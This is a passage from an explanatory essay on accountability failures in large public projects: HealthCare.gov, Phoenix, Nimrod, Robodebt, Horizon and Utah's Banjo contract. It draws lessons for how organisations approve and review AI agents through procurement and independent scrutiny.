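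The inspector general thought that clear leadership alone might have corrected many of the problems. The repair offers some support for this view. CMS brought employees and contractors together in one team and had the site working for large numbers of people within two months. But it also brought in outside experts and concentrated on the most important functions, so we can't tell from the recovery how much leadership contributed. Before launch, an owner would still have faced a public deadline, late policy decisions and political pressure to go ahead.

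### A pay system whose owners influenced its reviewers

Canada's Phoenix pay system had people in charge of its launch. The government introduced it in two stages, in February and April 2016, to pay 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. It expected the system to save about C$70 million a year. By June 2017, the government had more than C$520 million in outstanding pay errors, including overpayments and underpayments. In one April 2017 payroll, about half of employees received the wrong amount.

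Two official reviews seem to disagree about who was responsible. *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative* (2017), by the consultancy Goss Gilroy, describes fragmented accountability and recommends giving one office both accountability and authority for a change of this size. *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, describes three procurement department executives who controlled the project and, in effect, decided to launch it.

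Goss Gilroy and the auditors can both be right, because Goss Gilroy studied the whole reform, which also changed personnel procedures and moved pay staff to a new centre. Every department shared the duty to pay its employees correctly, but none controlled all the steps, and nobody was responsible for the overall result. The auditors concentrated on building and launching the software, which the three executives controlled and were responsible for.

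Those owners knew about serious problems. IBM had told the department that the system would cost C$274 million, but the approved budget was C$155 million. Instead of asking for more money, the executives removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the ability to process retroactive pay. They also shortened the gap between the two stages of the launch from seven months to two.

In June 2015 they cancelled a trial in one department that was supposed to find out whether the system was ready for the whole government. They cancelled it because the system had major defects and they couldn't reschedule the trial without delaying the launch. Eight months later, they launched the system in 34 departments and agencies at once.

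The auditors checked 111 of the 984 functions the department had planned for launch. Thirty were missing, and a fifth of the rest had failed their tests. The department didn't retest those that failed.

Phoenix had many committees but little independent scrutiny. The executives, or people who reported to them, chaired ten of the 11 committees that the auditors examined. The other was an external advisory group, and the executives passed its advice to the deputy minister, the department's most senior official. The department's internal auditors planned to examine Phoenix four times but never did.

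The department also paid S.i. Systems to review whether Phoenix was ready. The executives helped write the interview questions and approved the list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project. The reviewers raised significant concerns about contingency plans, security and future upgrades, but still concluded that the launch could go ahead on schedule.

One review of the Phoenix pay system was outside the executives' control. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets the government's pay policy, hired the consultancy Gartner to do it because departments were worried. On 11 February 2016, Gartner warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. It recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay needs and running the old system alongside the new one. The Secretariat sent the report to the procurement department before the launch, but the executives didn't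 consider its recommendations or tell their deputy minister about its most serious warnings. On 18 February, they told him everything was ready.

Fourteen other departments also reported significant concerns shortly before a January meeting of more than 30 senior officials. At the meeting, the project's representatives said they had solved the problems or had procedures to deal with them. The officials could advise but had no power to challenge the launch.

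Phoenix is the strongest of these cases against relying on named owners alone. It had three owners, and nobody recorded the decision to launch. A single executive with a written decision might have been more careful, but would still have been judging a project on which their own success depended, and would still have controlled what the deputy minister heard.

The deputy minister had only recently joined the department. According to the House of Commons of Canada's *Report on the Message from the Auditor General*, the Auditor General thought he should be held accountable for the launch of Phoenix, even though he "didn't cause the problem". He was responsible for making sure that independent oversight existed. Even if he couldn't judge the software himself, he could have asked somebody outside the project whether it was ready.

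### A safety adviser who did not read the reports

Britain's Ministry of Defence hired an independent adviser to help assess the safety of its Nimrod surveillance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The fire most likely started when escaped fuel reached a very hot pipe. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave examined the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

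The ministry's rules required a *safety case*, a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A safety case is similar to the safety judgement that the retailer's approval file lacked. Three organisations worked on the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, and it should have identified the danger from the pipe.

BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, was supposed to identify and assess the hazards. It left 40% of them "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. Haddon-Cave found that BAE representatives gave the impression at meetings in 2004 that the work was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

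The ministry's project team was BAE's customer. Its leaders had delegated the safety case to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision, and the team accepted BAE's work when it should not have. The independent adviser, a defence technology company called QinetiQ, sent a poorly briefed employee to the meeting where the others wanted its agreement. It supported approval even though no one at QinetiQ had read BAE's reports.

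An adviser at QinetiQ could have seen how many hazards BAE had left unresolved by opening the reports, so nobody had to hide the fire hazard for it to be missed. The people involved generally assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave thought this assumption had turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. A retailer could make the same mistake when renewing approval for an AI agent that has run for a year without a known leak.

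QinetiQ had no aircraft of its own to defend, but its independence achieved little because it did not examine the evidence. Before starting, a reviewer also needs to know exactly what her agreement will mean. Haddon-Cave criticised QinetiQ for never clarifying its role, which made it easier for the ministry to treat QinetiQ's presence as reassurance.

Haddon-Cave criticised the three organisations and named ten individuals. In 2010 the ministry created the Military Aviation Authority to regulate the safety of military aircraft separately from the teams that buy and operate them. Haddon-Cave's findings support giving reviewers more independence, but they also show that independent reviewers need time, skill and an obligation to read the file.

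### Legal doubts about Robodebt

Many people reviewed Australia's Robodebt scheme, and some recognised its main problem before ministers approved it. The scheme compared the earnings that benefit recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. It divided the annual figure equally among 26 fortnights, although the law based benefits on what they earned in each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while she receives benefits. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. The system therefore counts A$1,000 as unreported income for each fortnight she was unemployed. Unless she can show otherwise, she gets a demand for repayment.

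In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaging. The Federal Court said in a 2021 judgment that the government had wrongly recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 people.

The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, proposed the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy. In 2014 a legal adviser at Social Services warned that using averages in this way might not be consistent with the law. A February 2015 briefing to the minister, Scott Morrison, stated that the proposal would need new legislation. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee the next month mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem, and the committee approved it on 25 March.

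The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains how the objection disappeared. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal. Serena Wilson, one of the most senior officials at Social Services, accepted assurances that Human Services would not use averaging. Two of her colleagues knew that it would. They had thought averaging required new legislation, but changed their minds during March. Another colleague who had raised the legal problem returned to his old job and left the process.

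Some people at Human Services believed the scheme was lawful. Staff there had long used averages, but only when they couldn't find better information. The new system applied an average automatically when someone didn't respond, without first asking employers or other third parties. The employees who thought the scheme was lawful saw no difference in principle, but in practice the system could send out far more demands than people could investigate.

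The ministers had authority to stop the scheme but little capacity to examine it. Robodebt was one of 51 proposals in that portfolio's budget submission. The committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks. Its members usually relied on summaries from the finance department, and they also relied on department heads, who had signed the submissions. Finance officials must have understood that the projected savings depended on automatic averaging, but they raised no objection.

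The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, questioned whether Morrison knew that the proposal was misleading or dishonestly avoided asking. The National Anti-Corruption Commission disagreed and found no corrupt conduct by him. It reasoned that if he had asked why Social Services no longer wanted new legislation, the department's head would probably have consulted the same officials. Morrison would then have received a reassuring answer that he could reasonably have accepted.

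That argument helps Morrison, but it is troubling for companies that expect an owner to protect them by asking good questions, because the people who answer may be the ones whose work the owner is trying to check.

The commission concluded that, with competent independent legal advice, the scheme would very likely not have been approved without new legislation, if it had gone ahead at all. That conclusion can't be tested, but later events support it. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. Within about two months, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely by averaging.

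Independent scrutiny had already failed once, in 2017, when the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme. Wilson knew by then that it used averaging, but she intentionally misled his office. That April he concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. In 2018 an outside law firm told Social Services in draft advice that the method was unlawful, and the department left the advice unfinished.

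The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended attaching relevant legal advice to proposals that go to ministers. It also recommended that departments finish any draft advice within three months or record why they had decided not to. Both measures would make warnings less likely to be lost when officials summarise one another's work. The refund agent's owner could likewise ask for a list of tests that nobody completed.

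Official findings about individuals took much longer than the approval. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had together broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. It named two former department heads, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon. It could not impose workplace penalties on people who had left.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It reconsidered after an inspector found that the commission's head had mishandled a conflict of interest. In March 2026 it found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, had not. It did not refer anyone for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

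These findings are compatible because the two commissions applied different tests. Someone can manage a programme badly or break a code of conduct without acting corruptly. But a company that waits for an investigation to decide who was responsible may not find out until years after its customers needed to know.

Britain's Horizon scandal is a particularly clear example of people taking the blame for a system they could not control. Fujitsu supplied the Horizon accounting software to the Post Office, which blamed its branch managers for shortfalls in their accounts. About 1,000 people were convicted on the basis of Horizon evidence. The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report, published in July 2025, found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could produce errors, yet the Post Office maintained that the data was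 accurate. That volume dealt mainly with the harm and with compensation, and left questions about individual responsibility for later volumes.

### How AI purchases escape review

The projects above all went through some form of official approval, but a public body can also acquire AI without starting a new purchase. Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed 18 employees in seven American cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025) and found that AI often reached city departments outside the usual purchasing process.

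A city department may get AI through a free trial, a purchase too small to require competing bids, or a new feature in software it already uses. These routes can be sensible for ordinary office software, because a city doesn't want to hold a public competition for every cheap program. But they may leave the city no convenient time to ask what the AI will do, what data it will use or who can stop it.

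Eighteen interviews can't show how common these routes are across the country, but they do reveal a weakness in any plan that relies on procurement to catch every agent. Suppose the retailer's email provider adds an agent that can answer customers and open their order history. The price and contract stay the same, so procurement has nothing to approve. The customer-service manager may switch on the feature without realising that she is deciding to deploy an agent.

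The retailer could require approval whenever software gains the ability to take a new kind of action, even if no purchase is involved. It would also have to check which features are running, because employees can't apply the rule to an agent they don't recognise. This would take time, but less than fully reviewing every software update.

*Procurement as Policy* (2019), a legal article by Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, argues that governments often buy machine-learning systems as if they were ordinary goods, even though the design can contain policy choices. A supplier that sets the score at which software flags a person for investigation helps decide how many innocent people the government will investigate. The purchasing staff may check the price and delivery date without recognising that the score is a policy choice. The article doesn't measure how often this happens. The problem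 resembles the finance department's approval of the refund agent's payment limit.

In 2019 the Utah attorney general's office agreed to a five-year contract worth about US$20.7 million with Banjo, a company that promised to use AI to alert police to emergencies. The state suspended the contract in 2020 after press reports about the founder's past. The Utah State Auditor then examined the product and reported in 2021 that it didn't appear to use techniques that met the industry's definition of AI.

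The company had promoted the system by saying it had solved a simulated child abduction. The auditor found that the attorney general's office had accepted this claim without checking it. A skilled human operator might have produced the same result.

The office could have asked for a test in which its own staff made up an emergency scenario and watched the system respond. This might not have settled whether the software counted as AI, but it would have shown what the software could do without help. The retailer should be equally cautious about a supplier's recorded demonstration.

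Utah's experience also shows that a bad purchase can be discovered by chance. The state suspended the contract because of reports about the founder, and the technical examination came later. Without those reports, the state might have used the product for much longer before anyone checked how it worked.

### What inquiries can't show

Governments order major inquiries after serious failures but rarely examine successful projects in the same depth. A pay system that worked may also have had overlapping committees, an overworked leader and a consultant who warned against launch. Unless investigators compare failed projects with successful ones that had similar structures, they can't tell how much any one arrangement raised the risk.

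An inquiry that studies only failed projects can estimate how often failures followed a warning, but not how often successes did. Both figures are needed to judge how well warnings predict failure. Suppose, using invented figures, that one launch in ten fails and nine out of ten failures follow a written warning. If eight out of ten successful launches also follow one, the chance of failure after a warning is about 11%, compared with 10% for all launches. If only one in ten successful launches follows a warning, that chance is 50%.

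CMS staff had some reason to treat problems as normal. The agency had earlier launched a prescription-drug programme that needed quick repairs, and the programme's website opened about three weeks late. Some staff expected to fix HealthCare.gov the same way after launch. They were badly wrong, but their optimism looks more foolish to readers who know that only six people chose a plan on the first day.

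The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. He gave people descriptions of historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people judged the reported outcome more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Inquiry staff can reduce this bias by reconstructing what each person knew on a particular day, but they still choose which emails matter after learning what went wrong.

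Audits have trouble explaining why people ignored information. In the *Message from the Auditor General of Canada* (2018), the Auditor General wrote that the audit could establish how the Phoenix pay system failed but not why. People may have feared for their careers, misunderstood the warnings or believed that every large project had similar problems. Interviews can reveal these reasons, but people have an incentive to present their past decisions favourably.

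The remedies are also uncertain. An inquiry may find that a project lacked an independent reviewer, but that does not show a reviewer would have saved it. The Nimrod had an independent adviser and the Ombudsman examined Robodebt, yet both projects failed. The best evidence for a remedy comes from the few times something changed, such as when the Solicitor-General gave advice on Robodebt, but other pressures were also building then.

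The cases come from public bodies, whose records are easier for outsiders to examine than those of companies. Amazon's account of the Kiro interruption is much shorter than Canada's account of Phoenix. Companies may make decisions faster, and they usually don't have ministers or parliamentary deadlines. But their executives can control information and choose convenient reviewers, just as public officials can.

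### Comparing the failures

HealthCare.gov is the only case here that clearly lacked an owner for most of its development. Phoenix had executives in charge, and senior officials signed the Robodebt proposal. Weak challenges to decisions and blocked information were more common problems. In all four of the larger cases below, someone had recorded the danger, or serious doubts, before the failure, but the people who could have stopped the project did not act. In the Utah purchase, by contrast, the office does not seem to have obtained the evidence it needed.

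| Case | Who approved it? | Who knew of the danger? | Who could have stopped it? | Who answered afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov | CMS leaders. The agency's head signed the interim authorisation | Technical staff, contractors, consultants and some senior officials, each with part of the evidence | The head of CMS or the health secretary | The health secretary and CMS officials, before Congress |
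| Phoenix | Three executives, in effect, without a recorded decision | The executives, Gartner and several departments | The executives or their deputy minister | The Auditor General held the former deputy minister accountable for the launch |
| Nimrod safety case | The ministry's project team, with QinetiQ's support | BAE had listed the fire hazard but left its assessment unfinished | The project team, by rejecting BAE's work. QinetiQ could have refused its support | Haddon-Cave criticised three organisations and ten individuals |
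| Robodebt | A cabinet committee, relying on departments' assurances | Officials and lawyers who had questioned whether averaging was lawful | Ministers or the heads of the two departments | Officials faced conduct findings, and two people faced corruption findings |
| Banjo in Utah | The state attorney general's office | The supplier knew how its product worked. The office had not checked | The office, by requiring its own test before signing | The State Auditor published an account of the unchecked claims |
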